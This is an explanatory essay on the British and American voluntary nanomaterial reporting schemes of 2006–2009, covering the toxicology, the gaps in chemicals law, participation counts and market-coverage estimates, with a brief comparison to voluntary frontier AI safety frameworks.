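# Voluntary Nanomaterial Reporting Schemes and What They Suggest About Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks

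## Why were governments asking about nanomaterials before anyone knew their risks?

Voluntary nanomaterial reporting schemes were government programmes of the late 2000s that invited companies to describe the very small engineered materials they made or used, and to share what they knew about the dangers. Defra, the British environment department, ran one from 2006 to 2008, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched another in January 2008. Industry groups wrote their own voluntary codes of conduct in the same years. The officials who sent out the requests did not know which of the materials were dangerous, and they were asking partly to find out.

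An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A double strand of DNA is about 2 nanometres thick. Volcanoes and diesel engines also produce particles of this size, but these are not engineered nanomaterials because nobody makes them deliberately. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues in a European Environment Agency volume on early warnings, adds a condition that many definitions share, which is that the small structures must give rise to properties that the bulk material lacks.

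By the mid-2000s, ordinary shops sold products containing engineered nanomaterials. Sunscreen makers used nanoparticles of titanium dioxide and zinc oxide, which block ultraviolet light but leave the lotion transparent, unlike the older thick, white creams. Clothing makers put silver nanoparticles into odour-resistant garments because silver kills microbes. Carbon nanotubes, extremely thin and strong cylinders of carbon, went into sports equipment. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, began an online inventory of such goods in March 2006 with 212 products. Hansen and colleagues put the number for the following year at 580.

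A substance behaves differently at this scale partly because smaller particles have more surface for the same mass. Grinding a gram of particles 250 nanometres across down to 25 nanometres produces a thousand times as many particles, with ten times the total surface area. Reactions happen at the surface, so the finer powder can be far more reactive even though its chemical formula has not changed. At the smallest sizes, quantum effects also begin to change how a material absorbs light or conducts electricity. Manufacturers want these effects, but *Characterisation of carbon nanotubes in the context of toxicity studies*, a 2009 article, points out that the same features may be the source of any harm.

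Toxicologists distinguish hazard, which is the harm a substance can do, from exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or the environment. Risk combines the two, so a very hazardous powder in a sealed drum may pose little risk. *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products* (Kessler, 2011) reviewed the evidence on sunscreen. The evidence of hazard came from the laboratory, where titanium dioxide and zinc oxide nanoparticles had harmed algae, water fleas and frogs, and some types were toxic to human brain and lung cells in a dish. But several studies had found that very little of the material gets through healthy skin, and the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation that wanted tighter rules, concluded that going without sunscreen was more dangerous. The answer could be different for someone with a rash, a child who licks the lotion off her lips, or a lake where many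 people swim.

### A science without agreed tests

British policy on nanomaterials goes back to *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a study by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The two academies expected many benefits from nanotechnology and called for public debate about it. They worried about free nanoparticles, a small part of the field, and wanted research into the particles' health and environmental effects to start immediately. They also singled out carbon nanotubes for particular attention because the tubes resemble asbestos fibres in shape.

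In 1990, two research teams had already reported that titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide particles of 20 to 30 nanometres inflamed the lungs of rats much more than particles of 250 and 500 nanometres did. But the field had no settled way to turn such hints into a judgement about a given product, and the first problem was which unit to use for dose.

Toxicologists normally measure a dose by mass. If the harm from a nanoparticle depends on its surface area, two samples of equal mass can deliver very different doses, and a coarse powder may test as safe when a fine powder of the same material is not. In 1992 the toxicologist Günter Oberdörster and his colleagues reported that surface area predicted the effects of titanium dioxide in rats better than mass did, and another group later found the same for carbon black, a sooty pigment. Two other teams, working with titanium dioxide, silica and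 other particles, found no correlation with surface area. As late as 2007, specialists still disagreed about what a standard test should measure.

They also had reason to doubt how the tests delivered the material. Most nanotube studies put it directly into an animal's windpipe or abdomen, which is cheaper than making the animal breathe it but bypasses the defences of the nose and throat and spreads the particles unevenly. A 90-day inhalation study by researchers at the chemical company BASF in 2009 confirmed the lung inflammation that the cruder methods had shown, but also found inflammation in the nose, larynx and windpipe that those methods had missed.

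Samples of the same material could also differ. Kessler describes a 2007 experiment led by Andrew Maynard, a physicist who became well known for speaking about nanotechnology risk. His team bought two batches of carbon nanotubes from one company and shook them. The first batch gave off dense particles of about 100 nanometres, mostly shapeless carbon. The second tended to release larger, loose tangles of bundled tubes. A laboratory that tested only one batch would have learned little about how the other behaves in a lung.

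Measurement was worse outside the laboratory. The UK Government (2009), replying to an inquiry by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, agreed that its environment agencies should monitor manufactured nanomaterials wherever someone had identified a specific risk, but conceded that the tools and techniques to do so did not yet exist. Researchers were still working on instruments that could pick out engineered particles from a background of natural and accidental ones. Nanotubes were almost impossible to count inside the body. From the first round of a British research programme, 17 small projects that ended in 2009, officials concluded that the existing test guidelines needed review.

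Even a perfect test would have met a problem of numbers. Size, shape, coating and surface charge can each change how toxic a particle is, and they multiply. Take one chemical that manufacturers sell in five sizes, four shapes, five coatings and three states of charge:

5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 variants

One more coating would add 60 variants to the total. A single laboratory would need about 74 years to run a 90-day inhalation study on each of the original 300 variants, one after another. These figures are invented, but published estimates are also large. Kessler cites one estimate of 50,000 possible permutations of carbon nanotubes alone, and another that conventional animal tests on the nanomaterials then in commerce could take more than 50 years and cost more than $1 billion. Nobody proposed to test everything. Researchers had to choose which variants to test, and to choose sensibly they needed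 to know which ones companies were selling.

### The Edinburgh mouse experiment

In 2008 a team led from the University of Edinburgh published a result that gave some support to the comparison between carbon nanotubes and asbestos. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin lining around the lungs, usually decades after people breathe in the fibres. Long fibres are the dangerous ones. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, a 2010 review, describes the suspected mechanism. Macrophages, the immune cells that swallow and remove foreign particles, cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Their repeated failed attempts cause lasting inflammation. The Edinburgh team tested whether long nanotubes would set off the same response.

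The researchers tested four kinds of multi-walled carbon nanotube, which are made of nested cylinders, in different lengths and shapes. They injected 50 micrograms into each mouse's abdominal cavity, which has the same type of lining as the chest but is easier to reach, and examined the mice after 24 hours or seven days. The long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas, which are small clumps of immune cells around material the body cannot remove. Hansen and colleagues describe the reaction as similar in kind and degree to the one that long asbestos causes. Short nanotubes caused no significant inflammation after a day and no giant cells, another sign that the body has failed to remove material, after a week. The team also tested whether metal residues from manufacture caused the reaction. The water-soluble components of the samples had no significant inflammatory effect, which counted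 against that explanation.

A week was far too short for the experiment to show whether the mice would develop cancer. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, a 2009 article, points out that the experimenters documented acute inflammation but did not check whether it would persist or turn into mesothelioma. Because they had injected the tubes, they could not tell whether enough inhaled tubes would travel from the lungs to the lining, a gap that National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* also stressed. Nor did the experiment test whether workers or customers were breathing in long nanotubes. In what seems a fair reading, British ministers concluded that the work had shown only that nanotubes and asbestos share one step in the causal chain, not that they cause the same disease.

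Related experiments did not settle the question. Takagi and colleagues had already reported mesotheliomas in mice, but at 3 milligrams per animal, sixty times the Edinburgh dose, and in a strain with a defective tumour-suppressing gene. Sakamoto and colleagues found mesotheliomas in rats 40 weeks after a single injection of 240 micrograms. Muller and colleagues gave rats between 2 and 20 milligrams and found none after two years, but their tubes were less than a micrometre long, which fits the Edinburgh result for short tubes. These findings are compatible with length being what matters, but the animals, doses and samples differed too much for any regulator to derive a safe limit from them.

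The UK Government and the Royal Commission agreed in 2009 that there was no evidence of harm from nanomaterials. Advisers at Cambridge University told Defra that current uses of carbon nanotubes were unlikely to present a serious risk to the public, though they wanted further study. Agnes Kane, a Brown University pathologist whose own rodent work had found asbestos-like effects, told Kessler she was fairly confident there would be no epidemic of "nanodiseases" like the asbestos one. These opinions deserve weight, but they rested on limited information about what was on the market. In *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk*, Van Noorden quotes Ken Donaldson, one of the Edinburgh experimenters, as saying it would be great if there were no long fibres for the public to be exposed to. Maynard, a co-author of the study, told Van Noorden that little was known about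 which types of nanotube companies used in their products, and that few companies had joined the British and American reporting schemes.

Even the total quantity produced was a guess. Hansen and colleagues repeat two estimates of world production that can hardly both be right, about 900 tonnes of nanotubes in 2003 and 65 tonnes of nanotubes and fibres in 2006. The Washington inventory could not settle the matter because it relied on what manufacturers chose to advertise and did not record how many units they sold or how much nanomaterial each unit contained. Maynard told Kessler that by 2011 some manufacturers had stopped mentioning the nanoscale on their packaging or had switched to vaguer words such as "micronized". University scientists could study hazard using samples they had bought, but to study exposure they needed information from company files.

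### The gap in chemicals law

Governments can usually require companies to disclose what they know, but the main chemicals laws on both sides of the Atlantic were poorly suited to doing this for nanomaterials.

The American statute was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, or TSCA. It requires a company to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, meaning one not on the agency's inventory of existing chemicals. Bergeson and Dassa's *TSCA and Engineered Nanoscale Substances* quotes the legal definition of a chemical substance as one "of a particular molecular identity", which does not mention size. Titanium dioxide has the same molecular identity at 30 nanometres as at 300, so the EPA treated the nanoscale form as an existing chemical, and its manufacturer did not have to notify the agency. The EPA could order tests on existing chemicals, but it first had to find that the substance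 might present an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment, and it was short of the information needed to make either finding.

Critics attacked the identity rule immediately. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *EPA Takes First Step In Filling Nanotech Information Gaps*, Maynard objected that research already suggested that different nanostructures with the same molecular identity present different hazards. J. Clarence Davies, a specialist in environmental policy, added that the agency could not even identify which substances were nanomaterials, and urged it to use a TSCA provision that covers significant new uses of existing chemicals. Maynard advised the Project and helped write both the mouse study and the European chapter, so the three sources do not independently confirm one another. However, the rat studies of the 1990s, in which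 he had no part, also support his objection.

In Europe the obstacle was a weight threshold. REACH, the EU chemicals regulation that came into force in 2007, requires a company to register a substance and supply safety data once it makes or imports one tonne of it a year. A tonne is a small amount of an ordinary industrial chemical but can be a large amount of a nanomaterial. If the estimate of 65 tonnes for 2006 was right, a hundred companies making 650 kilograms each could have supplied the entire world market in nanotubes and fibres without any of them reaching the threshold. A company that made enough of the bulk form had to register it, but the original text did not explicitly require separate data on the nanoscale form. The academies had recommended in 2004 that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, but neither law did so.

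The UK Government listed several other rules that did apply, including a general duty to sell only safe consumer products and specific approval procedures for medicines and novel foods. *Characterisation of carbon nanotubes in the context of toxicity studies* was therefore too sweeping when it claimed in 2009 that there was "no legal requirement for toxicity tests". But a general duty to sell safe products gives a regulator no information about what is in them, and it is hard for a company to meet when toxicologists cannot agree on the test. Asking companies to volunteer what they knew was quicker than passing new legislation, which would have taken years and required drafters to define materials and thresholds that scientists were still arguing over.

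Frontier AI safety frameworks raise a similar difficulty. A framework is a policy in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written one. The companies also began writing them before experts had agreed on tests or on what level of danger is too high, and they hold much of the evidence themselves. The nanomaterial schemes have ended, so researchers can count who reported, see what they left out, and follow what happened once governments made reporting compulsory. People who study voluntary AI commitments therefore have reason to look at them.

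## What did the UK scheme ask for, and what did it receive?

Before launching the Voluntary Reporting Scheme (VRS), Defra sent a proposal for consultation to more than 120 interested bodies on 31 March 2006. It received 37 replies over the next twelve weeks, including fifteen from companies and trade associations, eight from civil society organisations and six from academics. Respondents included BASF, the glassmaker Pilkington, Greenpeace and the Soil Association. Defra (2006) summarised the replies that August and announced the scheme's final design. The scheme opened on 22 September 2006 and ran for two years. The government wanted to learn which nanomaterials British organisations were using and to add to scientific knowledge of how they behave.

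### Who could report, and on what

Defra first planned to approach only businesses that made, imported or used nanomaterials. After the consultation, it also invited universities, research organisations and firms that handle nanomaterials as waste. It set no minimum quantity, so even a laboratory making a few grams could report. Some respondents had argued against a minimum because they thought officials were unlikely to receive more data than they could handle.

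The scheme covered "free" engineered materials with at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. Many definitions stop at 100, but Defra accepted that some larger particles also have novel effects. The two-dimension rule included carbon nanotubes, which can be many micrometres long but are only nanometres across in the other two directions, and excluded thin films, which are small in only one direction.

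"Free" meant that the material was not fixed inside a solid. Titanium dioxide particles in a liquid sunscreen counted, but nanotubes in the resin of a tennis racket counted only if they could escape at some point in the racket's life, for example when it broke or went to a tip. The Institute of Technology Assessment (2010), part of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, called this a very narrow definition. That is fair for films and solids, but the size limit was generous, and Defra said it would welcome useful data on materials outside the definition.

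In a long data form, Defra asked companies what each material was made of, how they produced it, where it came from and what it was for. It also asked for any data on exposure, on toxicity to people and wildlife, and on how they managed the risks. Companies were to draw all of this from existing files. Defra promised not to ask for new animal tests and said it did not expect anyone to complete every field. It also asked companies to describe their test methods and to indicate where they had data but preferred to withhold them. Without that indication, officials could not have distinguished a company that had never tested its product from one that was keeping the results private.

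Defra promised to treat every submission as confidential unless its owner agreed otherwise. However, British freedom of information law allows anyone to request documents from a public body, and if someone requested a submission, Defra undertook only to consult the company that had sent it. The public would get quarterly updates in general terms, and officials would review the scheme every six months.

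At the launch, the Defra minister Lord Rooker said it was "critical" that as many organisations as possible took part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). Gabriel Aeppli, who directed the London Centre for Nanotechnology, liked that the scheme was voluntary and its format flexible. He said the paperwork should not hold back British innovation (Science Media Centre, *scientists respond to DEFRA’s nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*).

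### What the consultation predicted

Many respondents had warned Defra that companies would be very unlikely to submit anything that might help a competitor if it became public. Several suggested that a trade association should collect the data instead, and Defra agreed to accept submissions through third parties. Two respondents worried instead that companies would use commercial secrecy as an excuse to pick which data they sent.

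One respondent thought the length of the form would put companies off and proposed a short list of core items with a longer list of desirable ones. Defra conceded that the form was long but replied that its contents were only indicative. Others warned that, without standard tests, officials might be unable to compare toxicity results from different companies. Many also asked how Defra would use the data. It answered that government scientists and expert committees would analyse the data and compare them with the results of publicly funded research.

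Respondents disagreed on how long the scheme should last. Several saw little point in running it for more than a few months if companies only had to send information they already had. Four thought two years was too short because the science was so new. Defra kept to two years, partly so that companies could add to their first submission as they learned more.

The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006), whose 2004 report had started much of this activity, supported the scheme as a reasonable way to get information quickly, provided that industry contributed. But they pointed out that volunteers might not be representative, either in the materials they reported or in what they chose to reveal about them. This is a serious problem for a risk regulator, since a company with reassuring test results has more reason to come forward than one with worrying results. The academies wanted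 Defra to publish a list of participants so that retailers and investors could see who was co-operating. Defra did not take up this proposal in its response.

They also advised Defra to take steps to make reporting compulsory "without delay" if participation proved poor, and to use the regular reviews to decide. Some other respondents wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start, and several argued that this would cost very little more.

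### Thirteen submissions

By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions, four from industry and two from academia. Bergeson (2007) reports in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that the department believed a number of others were on their way. Companies had told officials that they were unsure what the scheme covered, lacked the resources to take part and worried about confidentiality.

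Three more industrial submissions arrived, making nine by September 2007. Defra recorded no new submissions in its quarterly reports of September 2007, December 2007 and May 2008, so the nine reported for May 2008 in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) are the same nine.

Defra first tried to improve the scheme by clarifying its instructions. In July 2007, its Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances reviewed the scheme and concluded that clearer guidance would bring in more submissions and more relevant data (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). Defra released the supplementary guidance on 12 March 2008, about six months before the scheme was due to end. According to Bergeson, it listed the data that companies should send and explained how each item bore on hazard, exposure or risk. Companies had gone without this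 explanation for the scheme's first eighteen months. The May report still recommended that the scheme's objectives and data requirements "be more clearly articulated" (quoted in Technology Law Source, 2008).

As a second remedy, Defra and the Technology Strategy Board, a government body that funded innovation, paid for a telephone survey of selected companies and researchers between May and August 2008. The survey was meant to find out what these organisations were doing with nanotechnology, and Defra offered telephone advice or a site visit to anyone willing to submit data. According to the Institute of Technology Assessment, the survey was also meant to discover why so few had responded. The only result it reports is one further submission, with no findings about the reasons.

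Published totals of submissions to the scheme differ. CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009) cites Defra's seventh quarterly report for a total of eleven, nine from industry and two from academia. The Institute counts twelve during the two years and one more after the telephone survey. In June 2009 the UK Government gave the total as thirteen. The most likely explanation is that the submissions were counted on different dates and one or two arrived late.

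The Institute's account of the survey fits less well. Defra had nine submissions when the calls were due to begin and ended with thirteen, so the calls could have produced at most four. Some of those four may just as well have come from companies that had read the new guidance or noticed the approaching deadline. In any case, the calls had a small effect.

The scheme received few submissions, but British officials later maintained that these had been useful. Their view appears in the OECD's *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011), which compares eight countries' experiences. The UK reported that it had obtained enough information to conclude that cerium oxide, a compound used in some diesel additives, posed no threat to health or the environment. It also said that data on carbon nanotubes had allowed a targeted response to their risks.

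The cerium oxide claim is hard to accept as it stands. In the four countries where companies reported on the material, the OECD found only two companies with data on human toxicity and one with data on toxicity to wildlife. In 2009 the UK was also leading the international testing of cerium oxide and zinc oxide through a £3.7 million project meant to establish, among other things, their likely ecological impact. The government would have had little reason to help pay for the project if it could already determine that impact from the submissions. Officials may well have learned something from them about how companies were using cerium oxide, but that is a more modest achievement.

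### A circular case against compulsion

Defra decided against compulsory reporting because, it said in 2006, it did not yet have "sufficient evidence on which to justify a mandatory reporting scheme". It expected to get that evidence from a programme of publicly funded research and from the VRS. But the VRS could produce evidence only if companies chose to report. If they didn't, officials would know no more about the materials than before, and the case for compulsory reporting would look no stronger.

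The government could have acted without a single submission if university toxicologists had shown that a common nanomaterial was dangerous. Defra described research as the centre of its approach and the VRS as a support. However, the academies complained in June 2006 that there was no directed research programme yet. Even with evidence of danger, officials would still have depended on companies for information about exposure.

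Defra's better argument was that a voluntary scheme would be quicker to introduce than a compulsory one, and the VRS did open less than six months after the consultation began. Small firms would also have needed staff time to comply with a legal duty. These are good reasons to start with a voluntary scheme, but weaker reasons to continue with one after a year in which almost nobody has used it.

Defra also seems to have demanded the wrong kind of evidence. A government reasonably wants some sign that a material is harmful before banning it or forcing companies to label it. But a duty to report is a way of finding out whether a material is harmful, and it is justified when officials need information that they lack and cannot easily get elsewhere. Defra acknowledged at the start of its paper that there was very little evidence on the risks. One can still object that a duty would cost more than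 the information is worth, but that is a different argument from the one Defra made.

The academies would have made reporting compulsory if participation was poor, whereas Defra said it would act if it became clear during the two years that more controls were needed. A lack of submissions would meet the academies' condition but not Defra's, because it does not show that anything needs controlling. Defra also did not say how many submissions would be too few, or prepare a mandatory backstop, which is a legal duty drafted in advance to take effect if a voluntary scheme falls short.

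Australian officials drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result. They told the OECD that the low response to Australia's own voluntary survey had become a major consideration in developing their proposal for regulatory reform.

### The Royal Commission and the government's reply

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of experts that advised the government, recommended in its 2008 report on nanomaterials that Defra make reporting compulsory. It also proposed a legal duty, absent from the VRS, for companies to tell the authorities as soon as they reasonably suspected that a material posed a risk to people or the environment. A company that complied would receive some immunity from criminal liability if the material later caused problems.

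Compulsory reporting would have shown officials the whole market, including materials that nobody had any particular reason to fear. The duty to report suspicions would have covered far fewer cases, but the most important ones. The offer of immunity addressed the legal risk of reporting. A company that writes to a regulator about a suspected hazard creates a record that a prosecutor could later use against it, so its lawyers may advise it to keep quiet or to avoid investigating too closely.

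The government replied in June 2009. It agreed that early information about possible risks would be very useful, but it did not consider a new legal duty "an appropriate way forward". It gave no reason, saying only that it had considered the idea carefully. Instead, it would look for "light touch" ways to encourage early warnings through its existing contacts with industry and researchers.

It did not adopt the immunity either. It said that companies already had legal duties to protect people and the environment, and that meeting those duties gave them no immunity from prosecution, although it might help their defence. In food law, for example, a business can argue that it showed due diligence. This describes the existing law accurately enough, but the Commission had proposed changing that law.

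The reply was less firm on compulsory reporting. The government favoured a revised, simpler scheme, which might cover who made or imported nanomaterials, in what quantities, and how industry used them, and so prepare companies for any future requirements under REACH. The government had not settled the design, but it would reconsider compulsion if it tried another voluntary scheme and industry did not respond. It now accepted low participation as a reason to reconsider, as the academies had urged three years earlier, but it again set no number or date.

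The government then asked for views on a national nanotechnology strategy. Respondents disagreed on whether reporting to the government would help companies deal with risks, and some thought it would merely add bureaucracy. Several of those who favoured reporting said that the existing scheme lacked support and that a compulsory one might work better. The summary of evidence, the UK Government's *Nanotechnologies* (2010), also gives "fear of penalty if risks are later identified" as a reason why companies might withhold information. The government had rejected a proposal to address that fear seven months earlier.

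The Institute of Technology Assessment reported that by December 2010 the prevailing view within Defra seemed to be that a revised REACH would collect the necessary information. This meant waiting, because the European group considering how REACH should treat nanomaterials was not due to finish until 2012, and the European Commission would propose changes only after that. The British government had pressed for a faster timetable.

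During 2012 and 2013, the Environment Agency surveyed 268 organisations on Defra's behalf to list who was making or using nanomaterials in the UK. Bergeson (2013), in *UK Creates List of Nano Stakeholders*, reports that 66 confirmed they were producing, using or distributing nanomaterials. The materials included silver, titanium dioxide, carbon nanotubes and graphene.

Thirteen submissions would be about a fifth of 66. That is only a rough guide to the earlier scheme's coverage, because the industry had changed in the intervening years and the 66 include only organisations that the agency had found and that confirmed their involvement. The agency knew its list was incomplete. It had relied on the membership directories of nanotechnology groups, and it planned to search consumer product databases for other companies the following year.

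## What did the US stewardship programme achieve?

The EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP) in January 2008, sixteen months after Defra's scheme began. EPA officials later wrote that they had learned from other countries' voluntary schemes that confidentiality, outreach and deadlines were needed, and they provided for all three. They heard from 29 organisations within a year, whereas Defra received 13 submissions in total. But most nanomaterials on the American market went unreported, and few of the participating companies sent any evidence on toxicity.

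### The Basic and In-Depth Programs

The full design is in the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Through the Basic Program, the agency invited companies that made, imported, processed or used engineered nanomaterials to send the information they had or could reasonably find out. This covered each material's identity, uses and known hazards, how people might come into contact with it, and the companies' precautions. The EPA supplied a form, adapted from the one manufacturers use to notify it of new chemicals, but accepted data in any format.

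The In-Depth Program was meant to produce new data, which Defra had never asked for. A company or group of companies would sponsor a representative material, review the existing evidence with the EPA and agree on a plan to fill the gaps. The plan might include toxicity tests, exposure measurements, or checks on whether protective equipment worked. The agency intended to start coordinating meetings 90 days after launch.

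Many people who commented on the proposal wanted target dates, because companies in voluntary schemes often wait until the last moment. The EPA therefore asked for Basic submissions within six months, by 28 July 2008, although companies could still report after that. It said it would consider the data received by then when deciding whether to use its legal powers to demand information, but it did not say how much data would be enough.

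The EPA offered participants little in return. It would list them on its website unless they objected, might give them feedback, and would protect their business secrets as it did for data submitted under TSCA, the main American chemicals law. Several commenters wanted participants to be exempt from any future reporting rules. Two asked for an amnesty for companies that realised, after joining, that they should have notified the EPA of a new chemical. The agency refused to exempt anyone from TSCA's requirements.

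Officials then wrote to, telephoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and spoke about the programme at over 30 meetings, so a lack of publicity is unlikely to explain much of the result. These figures come from the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), the main source on what the programme received.

Although the scheme's main attraction was speed, the EPA was slow to prepare it. The agency held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005, 31 months before the launch. Officials then consulted an advisory committee and two panels of scientists. At the second panel, in September 2007, several members said almost every property of a nanomaterial mattered to some extent, while others wanted the agency to focus on those most likely to have an effect.

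### A forecast of 240 submissions

US law requires federal agencies to estimate the paperwork involved in collecting information, even from volunteers. In its launch notice, the EPA assumed 240 responses to the Basic Program, at about 154 hours of work each, and 15 to the In-Depth Program. An earlier draft of the estimate, the EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, gives the reasoning behind the estimate of 240.

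The agency started from a National Science Foundation estimate that 1,455 companies worldwide were involved in nanotechnology in 2005, 42% of them in making or applying nanomaterials. It rounded the result to 600. Another source suggested that 80% of nanotechnology manufacturers had fewer than 20 staff, so the EPA assumed 480 small businesses and 120 large ones. It supposed that a quarter of the small businesses would report one material each, and half of the large ones would report two:

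480 × 25% × 1 = 120 submissions from small businesses

120 × 50% × 2 = 120 submissions from large businesses

That made 240 submissions from 180 companies over three years. The EPA also envisaged between 5 and 25 participants in the In-Depth Program.

This was a crude forecast. The 600 companies were spread around the world, and many would have had no reason to report to an American agency. The EPA said large firms might be more willing to report than small ones because they had more staff and more experience of chemicals regulation, but it gave no evidence for the rates of 50% and 25%. The numbers are still useful as a record of what officials hoped for before they knew the outcome.

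### What companies sent

Participation grew slowly after the July target date. The October figures below come from the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* web page, and the others come from the interim report.

| Date in 2008 | Organisations in the Basic Program | Nanomaterials reported | Companies committed to the In-Depth Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | 16 | 91 | 1 |
| 23 October | 25 | More than 113 | 3 |
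| 8 December | 29 | 123 | 4 |

By December, 29 organisations had reported to the EPA, 16% of the 180 companies it had forecast, and seven more had promised to. They reported 123 materials, about half the forecast of 240 submissions, but more than 60 of these came from Strem Chemicals, which supplies speciality chemicals to laboratories. Many of Strem's materials were metal particles that differed only in size or coating. For example, it listed silver particles in starch, in gelatin and in gum arabic separately. The other 28 organisations reported about two materials each on average.

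Most submissions described a material's physical and chemical properties, its actual or intended use, the basic manufacturing process and the company's precautions. Very few included studies of toxicity or of environmental fate, meaning where a material goes and how it changes after release. Some had no data on exposure or hazard, although the EPA had named these among the main kinds of information it needed to assess risk. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, said in a press release, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), that at most a few per cent of the materials had toxicity or fate data.

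The EPA could not tell why these data were missing. Defra had asked companies to flag any data they were withholding, whereas the EPA said only that it would be "informative" if participants explained why information was unavailable.

The public could see less of the submitted information than the EPA could. By October 2008, the EPA's web page *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* carried files from 11 organisations, ranging from 13 pages to 618. The two longest came from trade associations and covered carbon black and synthetic amorphous silica, which industry had been making for decades before nanotechnology became a field. Dow Chemical kept the identities of all three materials it reported confidential, and two companies would not let the EPA publish their names.

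The four companies in the In-Depth Program were SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. Their materials were carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle, so the volunteers included makers of the material that toxicologists had singled out for attention. But in January 2009, almost a year after the launch, the companies had only agreed to take part, and the EPA was still planning to open discussions with them about what to test. Companies' reluctance explains why only four joined, but the EPA seems to have been at least partly responsible for the delay in starting work with them.

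### How much of the market was missing?

To estimate coverage, the EPA needed a list of the nanomaterials on the American market, but it knew of no comprehensive one. Officials built a rough list from the company Nanowerk's online database of nanomaterials for sale and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' inventory of consumer products.

The EPA counted both nanomaterials and chemicals. Because TSCA does not distinguish chemicals by size, two sizes of titanium dioxide counted as two nanomaterials but one chemical. Nanowerk's database contained 2,084 potential nanomaterials. Officials removed those that the programme did not cover and those that TSCA would treat as new chemicals, which left 1,332 nanomaterials based on 199 existing chemicals. Many of these nanomaterials appeared to be research samples or made-to-order products. The EPA therefore counted a chemical as commercially relevant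 only if Nanowerk listed at least five product forms of it, and 55 qualified.

The consumer inventory then held 606 products, and officials could identify or reasonably guess the nanomaterial in 467 of them. They counted a chemical as commercially relevant if it was in at least one product, since someone was already selling it, and arrived at 48 chemicals.

The combined list had 91 commercially relevant existing chemicals. Companies had reported 28 of them to the NMSP, 13 only for research and development and 15 as being in commercial production.

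28 ÷ 91 = 31% reported in some form

15 ÷ 91 = 16% reported as in commercial production

The EPA wrote that "nearly two-thirds" of the chemicals appeared to be unreported, but did not show how it reached that figure. By the count used here, 63 of the 91, or 69%, were unreported. The EPA may have added four commercial chemicals that companies had reported but that were in neither database, which would make 32 reported and 65% unreported. If only reports of commercial production count, 84% were unreported.

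The EPA also wrote that companies had not reported "approximately 90%" of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The share of unreported chemicals was lower because a chemical counted as covered if a company had reported any one form of it. If ten chemicals were on sale in ten forms each, and companies reported one form each of three chemicals, they would cover 30% of the chemicals but only 3% of the materials. The share of materials matters more to a toxicologist because a particle's size and coating can change how toxic it is.

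The interim report charts the material totals but doesn't show the calculation behind the 90%. In *Nano Confessions*, a blog post for the Environmental Defense Fund, senior scientist Richard Denison compared the 123 reported materials with more than 1,600 on the market, a figure he then corrected to more than 1,800. On the corrected figure, companies had reported less than 7% of the materials on the market. Even that is probably an overestimate, because many of the 123 were research materials that nobody was selling.

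Denison's organisation also said that the submissions covered only one-seventh of the chemicals, which is consistent with the EPA's figures. Denison counted 34 of 238 existing chemicals, including those that companies made only for research, whereas the EPA's "nearly two-thirds" referred to the 91 that seemed commercially relevant.

All these percentages depend on weak data, as the EPA acknowledged. Nanowerk did not separate commercial from research materials or check the suppliers' descriptions. The Project's inventory depended on manufacturers' advertising. Both sources included goods outside TSCA, such as cosmetics, and some foreign products that the EPA assumed companies could import. Some of these flaws make the market look too big and others too small. The threshold of five product forms was also a judgement, and the EPA invited comments on it.

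A lawyer writing for Technology Law Source (2009) objected that neither database was designed for this purpose and that the EPA had no good reason to leave out new chemicals. The agency did have other information about new chemicals, having received more than fifty new-chemical notices for nanomaterials since January 2005. But it classed carbon nanotubes, of which Nanowerk listed over 400, as new chemicals, so the coverage estimate leaves out the material that had caused the most concern.

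The EPA also did not weight its count by quantity, so a laboratory's vial of platinum particles counted as much as a factory's output of titanium dioxide. BASF, DuPont and Evonik all reported titanium dioxide, so the NMSP may have covered a much larger share of the market by tonnage than by number of materials. The EPA did not estimate the share by tonnage.

### The EPA's case for success

Halfway through the programme, the EPA concluded that it "can be considered successful". The agency argued that in less than a year it had gained valuable information it would not otherwise have had, especially about companies' precautions and about materials still in the laboratory. It had identified 18 reported materials that might be new chemicals under TSCA. Companies had also reported 12 of the 14 types of nanomaterial that the OECD had selected for international safety testing, which the agency took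 as a sign that the programme had covered globally significant materials.

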